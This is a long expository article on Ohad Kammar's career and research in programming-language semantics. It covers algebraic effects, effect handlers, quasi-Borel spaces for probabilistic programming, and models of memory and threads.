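# Ohad Kammar: career and research in programming-language semantics

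## Background and doctoral work at Edinburgh

Ohad Kammar is Reader in Programming Languages at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics. He works on mathematical accounts of what programs mean, especially programs that change memory, make random choices or have other side effects.

### Meanings, effects and one memory cell

His main tool is denotational semantics, which gives each program a mathematical object as its meaning, built from the meanings of its parts. In *Programming Language Semantics*, a talk to his Edinburgh laboratory, Kammar (2011) began with the simplest case, the constant 0xBEEF, which is written in base 16 and denotes the number 48,879. The meaning of a longer expression is then calculated from the meanings of the shorter ones inside it by arithmetic. Two programs are equivalent when they denote the same object. Either can then replace the other inside a larger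 program without changing its meaning, because that meaning depends only on the meanings of the parts.

Simply comparing end results does not provide that strong guarantee. In the same talk, Kammar compared two programs that swap the values of x and y. The first stores x in a temporary variable, the second uses bitwise arithmetic, and both finish by setting the temporary variable to 0. They end in the same state when run alone, but if a third program runs alongside them and writes 1 to the temporary variable, the first program may lose the old value of x. Kammar acknowledged that the denotational approach requires harder mathematics and is slower to develop. He quoted the 2007 edition of a standard compiler textbook, which still used informal descriptions to explain the meaning of languages, and asked why the people with most to gain from semantics were not using it.

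Arithmetic is easy to treat this way, but computational effects are harder. An effect is anything a program does besides returning a value, such as changing memory, printing or making a random choice. Take a memory cell that holds one bit. A program that uses the cell and returns a result from some set A can denote a function rather than an element of A, because the result may depend on the bit and the program may change the bit. The function takes the initial bit and returns a pair containing the final bit and the result. If 2 stands for the set {0, 1}, and an exponent of 2 means "functions from that set", these functions form the set (2 × A)². A program that stores 1 and returns "true" denotes the function that sends both 0 and 1 to the pair (1, true).

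Around 1990 Eugenio Moggi showed that many effects follow a common pattern, the monad: a mathematical structure that describes computations with a given effect and how to run one after another. For the cell, running one program after another means handing the final bit of the earlier program to the later one. Moggi's account covers the computations but leaves out the operations that cause the effects. Gordon Plotkin, later Kammar's supervisor, and John Power put the operations first. An algebraic effect is an effect described by a set of operations and the equations that they obey. The cell has two operations. In `read(x, y)` the program reads the bit and continues as x if it finds 0 and as y if it finds 1. In `write(b, x)` it stores b and continues as x. Three equations govern them:

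- `write(b, write(c, x)) = write(c, x)`: a later write replaces an earlier one.
- `write(0, read(x, y)) = write(0, x)`, and likewise with 1 and y: a read finds the bit that the program last stored.
- `read(write(0, x), write(1, x)) = x`: reading the bit and storing it back changes nothing.

These equations are enough to generate the monad (2 × A)². Most monads used in semantics arise from operations and equations in the same way.

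### The doctorate

In his doctoral thesis, *An Algebraic Theory of Type-and-Effect Systems* (2014), Kammar traces his start in the subject to the Open University of Israel, where Vadim Grinshtein guided his early study of mathematics and Ehud Lamm introduced him to programming language theory. Philip Wadler suggested a doctorate in Edinburgh with Plotkin. Kammar joined the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science there, wrote a research proposal in February 2010 and submitted the thesis in mid-2013. The Edinburgh Research Archive gives its date of issue as 27 June 2014 and lists Plotkin and Alex Simpson, the second supervisor, as advisers. The examiners were Ian Stark and Nick Benton, who had written many of the papers whose results Kammar set out to generalise.

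Kammar's earliest paper listed on dblp, a computer science bibliography, falls outside the main line of his doctoral work. It is a 2011 paper with Giorgio Bacci and Vincent Danos on the statistical thermodynamics of reversible communicating processes. In his thesis, Kammar thanks Danos for bringing him back to measures and probabilities, which became central to his work a few years later.

### A theory for each set of effects

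Compilers improve programs by rewriting them, and effects limit which rewrites are safe. Suppose a program runs x := x + 1 twice. If the compiler computes x + 1 once and stores the result twice, x increases by 1 instead of 2. The same rewrite is safe for x := y + 1, where y is a different memory cell.

A compiler can tell these cases apart with a type-and-effect system, a type system that records which effects a piece of code may cause as well as the type of value it returns. David Gifford and John Lucassen introduced such systems in the 1980s. An annotation like `M : int ! {read}` means that M returns an integer and may read memory but has no other effects. By 2012, Benton and others had used such annotations to prove many rewrites correct, one language at a time. Wadler had asked in 1998 whether a general theory was possible, "avoiding the need to create a new effect system for each new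 effect".

Kammar and Plotkin gave such a theory in *Algebraic Foundations for Effect-Dependent Optimisations* (2012), presented at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. Their slides list six of the earlier papers under the heading "A language a paper". Their key observation, which they called "a novel banality", is that the labels in an effect annotation are just the operations of an algebraic theory.

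For the one-bit cell, the construction starts with read, write, the three equations and every equation that follows from them. An annotation is a subset of {read, write}, so there are four. For each annotation, the construction keeps only the equations, given or derived, that mention no operation outside that subset. Kammar and Plotkin call this step conservative restriction.

It matters that the derived equations count. None of the three starting equations mentions read alone, so a naive restriction to {read} would leave nothing. But `read(x, x) = x` does follow from them, by a detour through write:

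`read(x, x) = read(write(0, read(x, x)), write(1, read(x, x))) = read(write(0, x), write(1, x)) = x`

The outer steps use the rule that storing the bit already there changes nothing, and the middle step uses the rule that a read returns the last bit stored. No write operation remains at the end, so the equation belongs to the read-only theory. So does `read(read(x, y), read(z, w)) = read(x, w)`, which says that two reads in a row return the same bit. The write-only theory keeps the overwriting rule, and the theory for the empty annotation has no equations beyond trivial ones.

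Each of the four theories then generates its own monad: (2 × A)² for both operations, A² for read alone, (1 + 2) × A for write alone, and A for neither. Other researchers had already chosen these monads by hand, but here they follow from the equations. Restricting the operations reduces the number of distinct programs. If programs return no information, so that A has a single element, there are four programs up to equivalence when both operations are available. They can leave the bit alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or flip it. There are three with write alone, since flipping needs a read, and one with read alone, which is equivalent to doing nothing. A compiler may therefore delete any read-only computation whose result is unused.

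People write programs without annotations, so Kammar and Plotkin also gave conditions under which an equation between annotated programs still holds after the annotations are removed. The rewrites fall into three groups. Some, such as replacing a constant by its value, hold whatever the effects. Others come from a single equation, such as the one that lets V replace a read of a cell after the program stores V there. The most interesting group depends on a law that every program fragment with a given annotation must satisfy. Below, t and s stand for any such fragments, and the laws are written for fragments with two possible results.

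| Rewrite | Law | Where it holds, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard: delete a computation whose result goes unused | `t(x, x) = x` | read-only memory, nondeterministic choice |
| Copy: run a repeated computation once and reuse its result | `t(t(x, y), t(z, w)) = t(x, w)` | exceptions, read-only memory, write-only memory |
| Swap: exchange the order of two computations | `t(s(x, y), s(z, w)) = s(t(x, z), t(y, w))` | separate memory cells |

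Exceptions show why Discard and Copy need separate laws. Raising the same exception twice is no different from raising it once, so Copy is safe, but deleting a computation that would have raised one changes what the program does.

### A fair coin

A fair coin is the opposite case, satisfying the Discard law but not the other law. Let `toss(x, y)` continue as x or as y, each with probability 1/2. If both continuations are x, the program continues as x however the coin lands, so `toss(x, x) = x`. The Discard law therefore holds, and a compiler may delete an unused toss.

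The Copy law fails for a program that tosses twice and compares the results. With "equal" for x and w, and "different" for y and z, the left-hand side, `toss(toss(equal, different), toss(different, equal))`, has four equally likely outcomes, two of which are "equal", so the chance of equal results is 1/2. The right-hand side is `toss(equal, equal)`, where the chance is 1. A compiler that replaced the two tosses with one toss and a copy of its result would therefore change the program's statistics. Swap is safe here because two independent tosses have the same joint distribution in either order.

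There is also a middle case, which Kammar calls Weak Copy. If a program tosses a coin, ignores the result and tosses again, one toss is enough. Weak Copy holds wherever Discard or Copy holds. In his thesis, he presented it and two weakened forms of Swap as new to the literature on verified optimisation. All three came from small variations on the algebraic laws, which is decent evidence that the algebra can produce new results.

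People outside compiler research also read the table of laws. In a thread in the online forum archive *Category Theory* (2022), Sam Staton, the colleague who had brought Kammar to Cambridge, pointed the researcher Max New to the version on page 255 of the thesis. New replied that it was exactly what he had been looking for.

### From four annotations to hundreds

One memory cell has four annotations, few enough to check by hand, but ten operations give more than a thousand. Kammar and Plotkin's extended example combines exceptions, several kinds of memory, input, output and nondeterminism, and has 2⁹ = 512 effect sets. To keep this manageable, they built large theories from small ones, using two constructions that Plotkin and Power had studied with Martin Hyland. The sum of two theories combines their operations without adding equations between them. The tensor adds equations that make every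 operation of one theory commute with every operation of the other, as operations on separate memory cells do. Some rewrites can then be checked one operation at a time. For the rest, Kammar proved separate theorems about combinations.

Kammar and Plotkin closed the 2012 talk with caveats. They had no method for inferring annotations from a program, considered only equations, covered only algebraic effects, and had not treated every known optimisation.

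The thesis gives a much fuller account. Kammar formulated conservative restriction in category theory so that it also applies to recursive programs, whose meanings need more structure than sets and functions. He limited most of the other results to sets and functions because more general versions of the tools did not yet exist. He also studied completeness. A compiler's test is sound if every rewrite it allows is correct, and complete if it allows every rewrite that the annotations can justify. For example, a test that permits reuse of a computation only if the computation reads and writes separate regions of memory is sound, but it is incomplete once the language has exceptions, because a computation that may raise an exception is also safe to reuse. Kammar gave decision procedures for a small language with memory regions, exceptions and nondeterminism, and proved them sound and complete.

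It is unclear how much of this reached working compilers. The thesis presents a theory of how to validate optimisations, with one example language, and Kammar left to others the analysis that assigns annotations. He also left out the optimisations in Benton's papers that involve exception handlers; by then, handlers had become a separate project.

### Handlers in Action

The operation `toss` is only a name until some piece of code gives it a behaviour. An effect handler is program code that defines what an effect operation does, and can resume the program that called it. Plotkin and Matija Pretnar introduced handlers in 2009 as a generalisation of exception handlers. When a program raises an exception, the exception handler takes over and the rest of the program is lost. An effect handler also gets hold of the rest of the program, as a function k, and may call k once, several times or never.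 Here is a handler for a choice between two values, around the program with two tosses:

```
handle
  let a = choose(0, 1)
  let b = choose(0, 1)
  return (a = b)
with
  return x        ->  [x]
  choose(x, y) k  ->  k(x) ++ k(y)
```

The sign `++` joins two lists. The program stops at the first `choose`, and k stands for the rest of the program, which gives a its value, chooses b and compares the two. The handler runs k with 0 and then with 1. Each run reaches the second `choose`, where the same handler again tries both values. When a is 0, the comparison gives true and then false, and when a is 1, it gives false and then true, so the program returns [true, false, false, true]. If b were a copy of a, the program would return [true, true]. A different handler could draw a random number and call k only once, with x or with y, which would turn the same program into the coin experiment.

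Kammar, Lindley and Oury set out to popularise this style in *Handlers in Action*, presented at the functional programming conference ICFP in September 2013. Kammar had shown an early version at a workshop a year before, building an effect handler up from an exception handler step by step (Kammar, Lindley and Oury 2012). By that time he had a Cambridge address. The project began a long collaboration with Sam Lindley, then at the University of Strathclyde, with whom he later compared handlers with other control features. The three argued that a programmer who picks a monad fixes the implementation of an effect along with its interface. Combining several effects then means stacking monads in a definite order and moving operations through the stack by hand. With handlers the operations stay abstract, and each handler can deal with some of them and forward the others.

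The paper centres on a small formal language, λ-eff. Under its central rule, when a program reaches an operation inside a handler, the handler's clause for that operation runs with k bound to the rest of the program. The same handler wraps around k, so it also catches later operations. Kammar and his co-authors proved that every well-typed program terminates, and that a program with no unhandled effects returns a value of the promised type. Termination depends on the effect types. They also described "shallow" handlers, which handle one operation and leave the programmer to handle the rest of the program explicitly.

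Unlike the 2012 work, λ-eff does not require operations to obey equations, so a handler can break them. One handler in the paper logs every write to a memory cell. Run on a program that stores 2 and later 4, it returns the log [2, 4]. This breaks the first equation for the memory cell, because the log keeps the overwritten value. Programmers gain freedom, but a compiler can no longer rely on the equations that made its rewrites safe.

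The team wrote handler libraries for four languages: Haskell, OCaml, Standard ML and Racket. Only the Haskell one checked effect types, and when the authors added that check to an early version it exposed several bugs in their own test examples. They measured the Haskell library against existing code on a desktop computer, with these results in milliseconds:

| Task | Existing code | Handlers |
| --- | --- | --- |
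| Count down from 10⁸ in a memory cell | 51 | 77 |
| Send 10⁸ numbers through a simple pipeline | 3,398 (1,304 with special rewrite rules) | 1,820 |
| Run a pipeline of 2¹³ nested parts | 1,931 (877 with special rewrite rules) | 3,147 |
| Place 20 queens on a chessboard | 160 | 237 |
| Evaluate an expression with logging | 6,516 | 6,526 |

Where Kammar and colleagues tried several implementations of handlers, the table shows the one based on continuations, which performed best on most tasks. A more obvious implementation, which builds the program as a tree and then walks over it, took 5,083 milliseconds for the countdown, about a hundred times as long as ordinary code. They concluded only that handlers need not cripple performance, and a few micro-benchmarks can't support much more than that. They expected compilers with built-in handlers to perform better than a library.

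Handlers have since spread beyond these libraries, which are now history. Hillerström, Lindley and Atkey (2020) cite uses in asynchronous, concurrent and probabilistic programming. Speed remained a problem for some time. In *Efficient Compilation of Algebraic Effect Handlers*, Karachalias, Koprivec and colleagues still found most programs with handlers much slower than hand-written code. They narrowed the gap with a compiler that uses effect types to decide which rewrites to make, much the kind of optimisation that Kammar's thesis is about. Several languages now offer handlers in some form. The online *effects bibliography* links to a comparison of how various programming languages implement effects and handlers, and lists software including Desk, a statically typed functional language with its own effect system. Work on the algebraic side also continues, and at POPL 2026 Kammar, Lindley,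 Staton and two co-authors extended it to programs that create threads as they run.

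## Cambridge and Oxford: effects and probability, 2012 to 2018

Kammar had moved to Cambridge by September 2012, before finishing his thesis. He moved to Oxford in 2016 and stayed until late 2018. According to a secondary profile, he worked at Cambridge with Staton (2012 to 2013), Peter Sewell (2013 to 2014) and Glynn Winskel (2014 to 2016), then joined Staton's Oxford project (2016 to 2018) and held a fellowship at Balliol College (2017 to 2018).

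His papers support the sequence but don't confirm every date. *On the Expressive Power of User-Defined Effects* (Forster, Kammar and colleagues, 2016) lists both universities as his address, and its funders include the projects that the profile connects with Winskel and Sewell. *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference* (Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) lists him at Oxford and acknowledges a Balliol fellowship without naming the holder. In 2015, Kammar helped found a programming-language seminar for the south of England with Dominic Mulligan and Jeremy Yallop, later a co-author.

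### Handlers and their two rivals

Forster and colleagues compared effect handlers with two older ways for programmers to define their own effects, monadic reflection and delimited control. In monadic reflection, the programmer supplies a monad and gets one operator that turns monadic code into an effect that looks native to the language, and another that turns code using the effect back into monadic form. Delimited control has an operator, `shift`, that captures the rest of the program up to the nearest enclosing `reset` and passes it on as a function, much like the k that a handler receives.

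Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so comparing effect handlers, monadic reflection and delimited control needs a stricter test. Kammar and his coauthors added each feature to the same small core language and looked for macro translations, which rewrite the added constructs piece by piece and leave the core language unchanged. If types are ignored, each feature can express the other two. When types are taken into account, monadic reflection can still express delimited control, but neither can express effect handlers. The researchers conjectured that the remaining three translations are also impossible.

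The impossibility proof is a counting argument. It uses an operation, `tick`, that returns no information. The programs that call `tick` 0 times, once, twice and so on all have the same type, and for any two of them some handler gives different results. In the typed language for monadic reflection, however, every type built from finite sets has only finitely many meanings. A translation that preserved types would therefore give two of these programs the same meaning, and no handler could then give different results for them.

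This depends on the core language having no numbers or lists. The authors warned that inductive types would leave gaps in the proof, and conjectured that polymorphism, which lets one piece of code work at many types, would make their untyped translations typeable. They noted that the three are often practically equivalent in a full language such as Haskell or OCaml. The result is more useful for designing a type system than for choosing a library.

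### Programs that return random functions

Half of the ten papers Kammar lists from 2016 to 2018 are about probability. A probabilistic program makes random choices and so describes a statistical model. In languages such as Church, Anglican and Venture, the programmer can also supply observed data, and a general-purpose algorithm estimates the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data.

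*A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) starts with an Anglican program that fits a straight line to five points. The program draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions, defines the line as a function, weights it by how well it fits the data, and returns it. The result is a probability distribution over functions from the real line ℝ to itself.

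Such a result is hard to handle in standard probability theory, which uses measurable spaces. A measurable space is a set with a chosen family of subsets, the ones that can have a probability. The family must be closed under complements and countable unions. A function is measurable if the inverse image of every chosen subset is also a chosen subset. To treat functions as data, one needs to make the set of measurable functions ℝ → ℝ into a measurable space on which evaluation, the map that takes f and r to f(r), is measurable. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of subsets achieves this.

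Evaluation is not measurable because of the complexity of Borel sets, the subsets of ℝ that can be built from intervals by complements and countable unions. Some take many more rounds of building than others, and no countable stage is late enough for all of them. If evaluation were measurable, the set of pairs (f, r) with f(r) = 1 would be complete at some countable stage. That stage would bound the complexity of the set of r with f(r) = 1 for every f at once. But every Borel set is the set of r with f(r) = 1 for some measurable f, so no such bound exists.

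Kammar and his co-authors had already found one way around this in *Semantics for Probabilistic Programming* (Staton, Yang and colleagues, 2016), which moved to a much larger category of functors, where function spaces exist. This category is more abstract, and two different maps in it can agree at every point. That makes comparing programs awkward, because the meanings of two programs may differ even when the programs agree on every input.

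### Quasi-Borel spaces

In June 2017, Chris Heunen, Kammar, Staton and Hongseok Yang presented a more concrete solution at LICS, a conference on logic in computer science where Kammar also presented a new model of memory. They started from how probabilists use measurable spaces: all randomness comes from one sample space, and a random variable is a measurable function out of it. The chosen subsets of the target mostly serve to determine which functions count as random variables. Heunen and colleagues therefore left out the subsets and chose the functions directly, with ℝ as the sample space.

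A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection M of functions ℝ → X, its random elements, that satisfies three axioms:

- Every constant function is in M.
- If α is in M and g : ℝ → ℝ is measurable, then α ∘ g (first g, then α) is in M.
- If countably many disjoint Borel sets S₁, S₂, … make up ℝ, and α₁, α₂, … are in M, then the function that agrees with αᵢ on each Sᵢ is in M.

The constant functions stand for values that involve no chance. The second axiom allows a program to process its source of randomness before using it. The third lets it branch, using a different random element in each case.

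A map f from X to Y is a morphism, the counterpart of a measurable function, if f ∘ α is a random element of Y whenever α is a random element of X. As a quasi-Borel space, the real line has the measurable functions ℝ → ℝ as its random elements. Between standard Borel spaces, which include ℝ and all countable sets and cover most of everyday statistics, the morphisms are exactly the measurable functions.

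The points of the function space Yˣ are the morphisms from X to Y. A function α from ℝ to Yˣ is a random element if the two-argument map (r, x) ↦ α(r)(x) is a morphism from ℝ × X to Y. Evaluation is then a morphism almost by definition. A random element of Yˣ × X consists of a random function α and a random argument β, which evaluation turns into r ↦ α(r)(β(r)). This is the two-argument map applied to the random element r ↦ (r, β(r)) of ℝ × X, so it is a random element of Y.

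Aumann's theorem still holds, but it applies to the measurable sets of pairs (f, r) that can be built from rectangles. The quasi-Borel product of the function space and ℝ has more measurable sets than these, which allows the evaluation map, sending (f, r) to f(r), to be measurable.

A probability distribution on X is a pair (α, μ) of a random element α and an ordinary probability measure μ on ℝ. A sample from it is α(r), where r is drawn from μ. The expected value of a morphism h : X → ℝ is the ordinary integral of h(α(r)) with respect to μ. Two pairs count as the same distribution if every such h has the same integral under both.

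These distributions form a quasi-Borel space P(X), whose random elements have the form r ↦ (α, g(r)), with a fixed α and a measurable family g of measures on ℝ. P is a monad, so it defines how to run one random program after another. If the first program has distribution (α, μ) and the second is a morphism f from X to P(Y), then f ∘ α is a random element of P(Y), so it has the form r ↦ (β, g(r)). The combined program draws r from μ, draws s from g(r) and returns β(s). The order of two independent draws does not matter, so the Swap law from Kammar's thesis holds for continuous distributions as well as for coins.

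### A random line

A random line f(x) = ax + b, with a and b drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, gives an example of a distribution over functions. The function α sends each pair (a, b) to the line x ↦ ax + b. It is a random element of the function space because ax + b is jointly measurable in a, b and x. Each pair is a point in the plane rather than on the real line, but a measurable one-to-one correspondence between the plane and the real line lets a single real number represent it, and the choice of correspondence doesn't affect the result. Together, α and the joint distribution of (a, b) determine the distribution over functions.

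Evaluation at 2 is a morphism, so f(2) = 2a + b also has a distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2² × 1 + 1 = 5. Similarly, f(1) = a + b has variance 2, and the covariance of f(1) and f(2) is 2 + 1 = 3. The distribution over lines therefore determines the distribution of the value at each point and how the values at different points vary together.

Suppose a measurement of the line at x = 2 gives 6, with normal noise of variance 1. The program weights each line by the likelihood of that measurement given the line, then divides by the total weight. The average line is then 2x + 1, and the variance of f(2) falls from 5 to 5/6. Because f(1) and f(2) covary, the measurement at x = 2 also reduces the variance of f(1), from 2 to 1/2. If the total weight is zero or infinite, no posterior exists, and the semantics of Heunen and colleagues returns an error.

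The paper acknowledges that computing with a and b directly would give the same numbers without any space of functions, but points out that this means rewriting the whole program. With function spaces, the part that handles the data relies only on f being a function, so fitting polynomials, or even small programs, requires changing only the lines that draw f.

Using ℝ as the only source of randomness is also useful in pure probability theory. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite random sequence whose distribution stays the same under any reordering behaves as if its terms were drawn independently from a single randomly chosen distribution. The theorem fails for some measurable spaces, but Heunen and colleagues proved a version for all quasi-Borel spaces. They called it weak because it covers only finite initial stretches of the sequence and compares distributions only on the measurable sets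 built from rectangles.

### Checking inference algorithms

Posteriors rarely have a simple formula, so probabilistic languages rely on approximate algorithms, which are easy to get wrong. An early version of lightweight Metropolis–Hastings, a popular method, had a bug in its rule for accepting new samples. Ścibior and colleagues set out to prove such algorithms correct by treating each one as a series of steps that turn one representation of a probabilistic program into another. Each representation stands for a weighted distribution, and a step is valid if it leaves that distribution unchanged.

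A simple representation is a list of weighted results. The list (¼, heads), (¼, heads), (½, tails) has the same meaning as (½, heads), (½, tails), so merging repeated entries is valid. A chain of valid steps is also valid and needs no new proof. Many of the representations contain functions as data, such as the rest of a paused program, so Aumann's problem returns for continuous distributions. Quasi-Borel spaces solve it, but using them required extending the 2017 theory from probabilities to weights with any total. The extended theory restricts the measures so that the order of integration never matters, though it can matter for measures in general.

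They treated sequential Monte Carlo in this way. The algorithm runs many copies of the program, called particles, and pauses each one when it reaches an observation. It then resamples, drawing a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, and lets them continue. They proved that each of these operations is valid, and therefore that the whole algorithm is valid for any number of particles and steps.

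Trace Metropolis–Hastings keeps a single run of the program, recorded as the list p of random numbers that it used. To propose a new run q, it picks a random place in the list, keeps the numbers before it and draws the rest afresh. It accepts q with probability ρ, or with certainty if ρ is above 1, where w is the weight of a run and |p| is the length of p:

`ρ = (w(q) × (|p| + 1)) / (w(p) × (|q| + 1))`

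Suppose that p has three random numbers and weight 0.2, and q has one number and weight 0.1. Then ρ = (0.1 × 4) / (0.2 × 2) = 1, and the algorithm always accepts q. If the rule ignored the lengths, the algorithm would accept q only half the time, and the samples would not follow the posterior. Ścibior and colleagues proved that the rule with the lengths is valid. They then combined it with sequential Monte Carlo to get resample-move, a more elaborate algorithm whose correctness followed from that of its parts.

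A valid step preserves the distribution that a representation stands for, but may not make sampling faster or more accurate. The paper states that its method cannot express how quickly an algorithm converges, which is often what a statistician most wants to know. It also leaves out Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, two widely used methods, because they need derivatives.

### Adding recursion

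The 2017 theory also lacked unbounded recursion, which many probabilistic programs use. For example, a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads and then returns the number of tosses has no fixed limit on its running time. The usual remedy is domain theory, in which a recursive program is the limit of better and better approximations. If the coin program stops after at most n tosses, it returns each k from 1 to n with probability 1/2ᵏ and gives no answer with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of no answer shrinks to zero, and in the limit the program returns each positive integer k with probability 1/2ᵏ.

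To make this work for function spaces and continuous distributions together, Matthijs Vákár, Kammar and Staton gave quasi-Borel spaces an order. In an ω-quasi-Borel space, every increasing chain of elements has a limit, limits of random elements are again random elements, and morphisms preserve limits. They presented the idea in *A domain theory for statistical probabilistic programming* (Kammar, Vákár and Staton, 2018) at a workshop that September, while Kammar was still at Oxford. The full version won a Distinguished Paper award at POPL in January 2019, and the conference programme listed him at Edinburgh.

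*A Domain Theory for Statistical Probabilistic Programming* (Vákár, Kammar and Staton, 2019) gives a semantics that covers recursive types, such as a type of values that includes functions from values to values. It can therefore model untyped languages similar to Church and WebPPL. The semantics is adequate, which means that programs with the same meaning are interchangeable inside any larger program. Independent draws can still be reordered, a property that had been hard to get. Claire Jones and Plotkin had built a probability monad for domains in 1989, but researchers still disagreed about which category with function spaces to use for it.

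### Alternatives and current use

There are alternatives to quasi-Borel spaces. In the same POPL session as Ścibior and colleagues, Thomas Ehrhard, Michele Pagani and Christine Tasson presented a semantics based on measurable cones. *Semantics of higher-order probabilistic programs with conditioning* (2019) interprets programs as linear operators between ordered Banach spaces, and treats Bayesian inference as taking the adjoint of an operator. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* returns to ordinary domains and restricts the distributions so that independent draws can be reordered. It also replaces true real numbers with exact real arithmetic, which is closer to what a computer can do.

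Patrick Forré's quasi-measurable spaces are closer to the original. They drop the third axiom, which concerns gluing pieces together, and allow sample spaces other than ℝ. They still have function spaces, so function spaces don't depend on the gluing axiom. In the 2017 theory, that axiom mainly ensures that disjoint unions behave properly, which matters for programs that branch.

Other researchers took up the theory early. In *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (2018), Sato, Aguirre and colleagues used it to build a logic for proving properties of such programs. *Denotational Foundations for Expected Cost Analysis* (2024) uses the ordered version because the plain version cannot handle unbounded recursion.

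By 2026, authors were defining quasi-Borel spaces in an appendix and then using them. *GradInf* (2026) does so for a language in which estimating a gradient becomes probabilistic inference. *Compositional Information Geometry of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses them for spaces of functions and random functions, alongside a separate structure for geometry. Researchers also continue to look for alternatives. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) builds its model from standard Borel spaces that already carry a probability measure, and names quasi-Borel spaces as the most relevant earlier work.

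## Return to Edinburgh: memory, concurrency and programming tools

Kammar moved back to Edinburgh between September 2018 and January 2019. Much of his work there has been supported by a Royal Society University Research Fellowship, a long-term award for early-career scientists. The first phase was under way by June 2023, when he and his co-authors acknowledged it in a paper. The second phase, a renewal titled "Foundations for Type-Driven Data Science", runs from 2024 to 2026, according to Imperial College London's project page *type driven data science infrastructure for idris2*. By 14 November 2025 he was Reader in Programming Languages (University of Edinburgh, 2025). He belongs to the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science, where he did his doctorate. In late 2025 Justus Matthiesen was working with him on the fellowship project.

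### Memory cells that point to one another

The one-bit cell from Kammar's thesis exists before the program starts, whereas most real programs create cells as they run and store pointers to other cells in them. While Kammar was still at Oxford, he, Levy and colleagues modelled this kind of memory in *A monad for full ground reference cells* (2017). "Full ground" means that a cell may hold plain data or pointers, but not functions. A stored function could call itself through memory, allowing unbounded recursion.

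A list that loops back on itself shows the difficulty. Suppose that a `bool` cell holds true or false, and that a `boolList` cell holds either the empty list or a pair of pointers, one to a `bool` cell and one to the `boolList` cell where the list continues. This program creates one cell of each sort and returns a pointer to the second:

```
letref x := true, y := (x, y) in y
```

The first element of the list is true and the rest is y again, so following the pointers gives true forever.

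The possible lists depend on which cells exist. The model therefore gives each type a separate set of values for every *world*, where a world is a finite collection of cells labelled with their sorts. In a world with m `bool` cells and n `boolList` cells, a list cell has 1 + m × n possible contents: the empty list, or a pair of pointers, one to a `bool` cell and one to a `boolList` cell. In the world that contains just x and y, the possibilities are the empty list and (x, y).

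Models of simpler memory had also used worlds, and they relied on being able to shrink the memory. If a memory has ten one-bit cells, one can drop seven and the other three still have valid contents. This fails with pointers, because if two list cells point to each other and one is removed, the other points to nothing. Kammar and colleagues made the memory grow instead. Their basic step, an *initialisation*, goes from one world to a larger one and supplies a value for every new cell. These values may point to old or new cells, so the looped list is an initialisation from the empty world. The language accepts only finished values when initialising cells, because a computation might try to read a cell that has no contents yet.

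The resulting monad resembles (2 × A)², the monad for the one-bit cell. A computation takes the contents of memory, in the current world or any larger one, and returns a result and new contents, perhaps with extra cells. Two outcomes count as the same if they differ only in new cells that nothing can reach, as if a garbage collector had removed them.

A computation that reveals no pointers therefore has the same meaning as a plain value, and a compiler may delete a cell that the program creates and never uses. In some rival models, which are based on relations, `let x = new true in true` and `true` have different meanings, and a further construction is needed to show that no program can distinguish them. Those models are simpler, though, and cover more effects. Kammar and colleagues also proved that programs with the same meaning are interchangeable inside larger programs, and that the usual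 equations for simpler memory still hold.

Their model still gives different meanings to some programs that should ideally have the same meaning. For example, it distinguishes a function that always returns true from one that reads a private memory cell that holds true and that no other code can change. Game semantics, which treats a program as a player in a dialogue with its surroundings, would normally give both functions the same meaning.

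### Counting the cells in a loop

The 2017 model also contains computations that no program can express. One takes a list cell and counts all the cells reachable from it. The count is 2 for the looped list above and 2n for a loop of n nodes, each with its own `bool` cell, so it has no upper limit. The language has no recursion, so each program has a fixed limit on how many pointers it can follow.

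In August 2026, van Rooij, Kammar and colleagues proved in *Finitary Semantics for Full Ground Local State* that the model includes a counter of this kind. They used a slightly simpler sort of cell, which holds either nothing or a pointer to another cell of the same sort. Such computations allow the model to distinguish between programs that no program could tell apart, and they also make it harder to describe memory by operations and equations. The operation `read(x, y)` has two continuations because a bit has two values, but the counter would need infinitely many.

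Van Rooij and colleagues objected to the alternative of adding counting to the language as a built-in operation, arguing that it would either expose details of the language's memory management or force a slow garbage collection.

Their smaller model keeps only the computations that divide all possible memories into finitely many cases. Take a program that receives a list cell y and turns an empty list into a loop. It has two cases:

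- If y holds the empty list, the program creates a cell x holding true, stores (x, y) in y and returns y.
- If y holds a pair of pointers (a, b), the program leaves memory alone and returns y, whatever a and b contain.

Here a and b are variables for parts of memory that the program never examines. The cases must cover every possible memory without overlapping. The team proved that running one such computation after another gives a computation of the same form, so these computations make up their own monad. Programs with the same meaning remain interchangeable.

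For the one-bit cell, three equations generate the whole monad. Nobody has yet found the corresponding list of equations for cells that hold pointers, though it would clearly include some, such as the one for swapping the order of writes to two different cells. The main frameworks for writing such a list require finitely many cases, and the smaller model meets that condition.

### Threads

Kammar, Sam Lindley and Cristina Matache, three of the four authors of the 2026 memory paper, had already helped to find a complete list of equations for another effect, the creation of threads. Threads are parts of a program that can run at the same time. Earlier attempts to treat them as an algebraic effect had run into trouble, even though effect handlers had inspired successful software libraries for concurrency. Kammar, Liell-Cock and colleagues (2026), in *An Equational Axiomatization of Dynamic Threads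 via Algebraic Effects*, succeeded by giving every thread an ID that programs can pass around. Their theory has four operations:

- `fork(a.x(a), y)` creates a child thread that runs y. The parent receives the child's ID, a, and continues as x(a).
- `wait(a, x)` waits for thread a to stop, then continues as x.
- `stop` ends the current thread and releases any threads that are waiting for it.
- `act(σ, x)` performs an action σ, such as printing a letter, then continues as x.

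The meaning of a complete program is a set of actions with a partial order that records which actions must come before others. If a parent waits for its child to print B and then prints A, B comes before A, but if the parent does not wait, A and B are unordered.

A larger example has four threads that each print one letter. The thread that prints C waits for A and B, while the one that prints D waits only for B. Five outputs are possible: ABCD, ABDC, BACD, BADC and BDAC. A diagram of this order is shaped like the letter N. No program can produce the order just by running pieces one after another or side by side, but a program that uses thread IDs can do it in a few lines.

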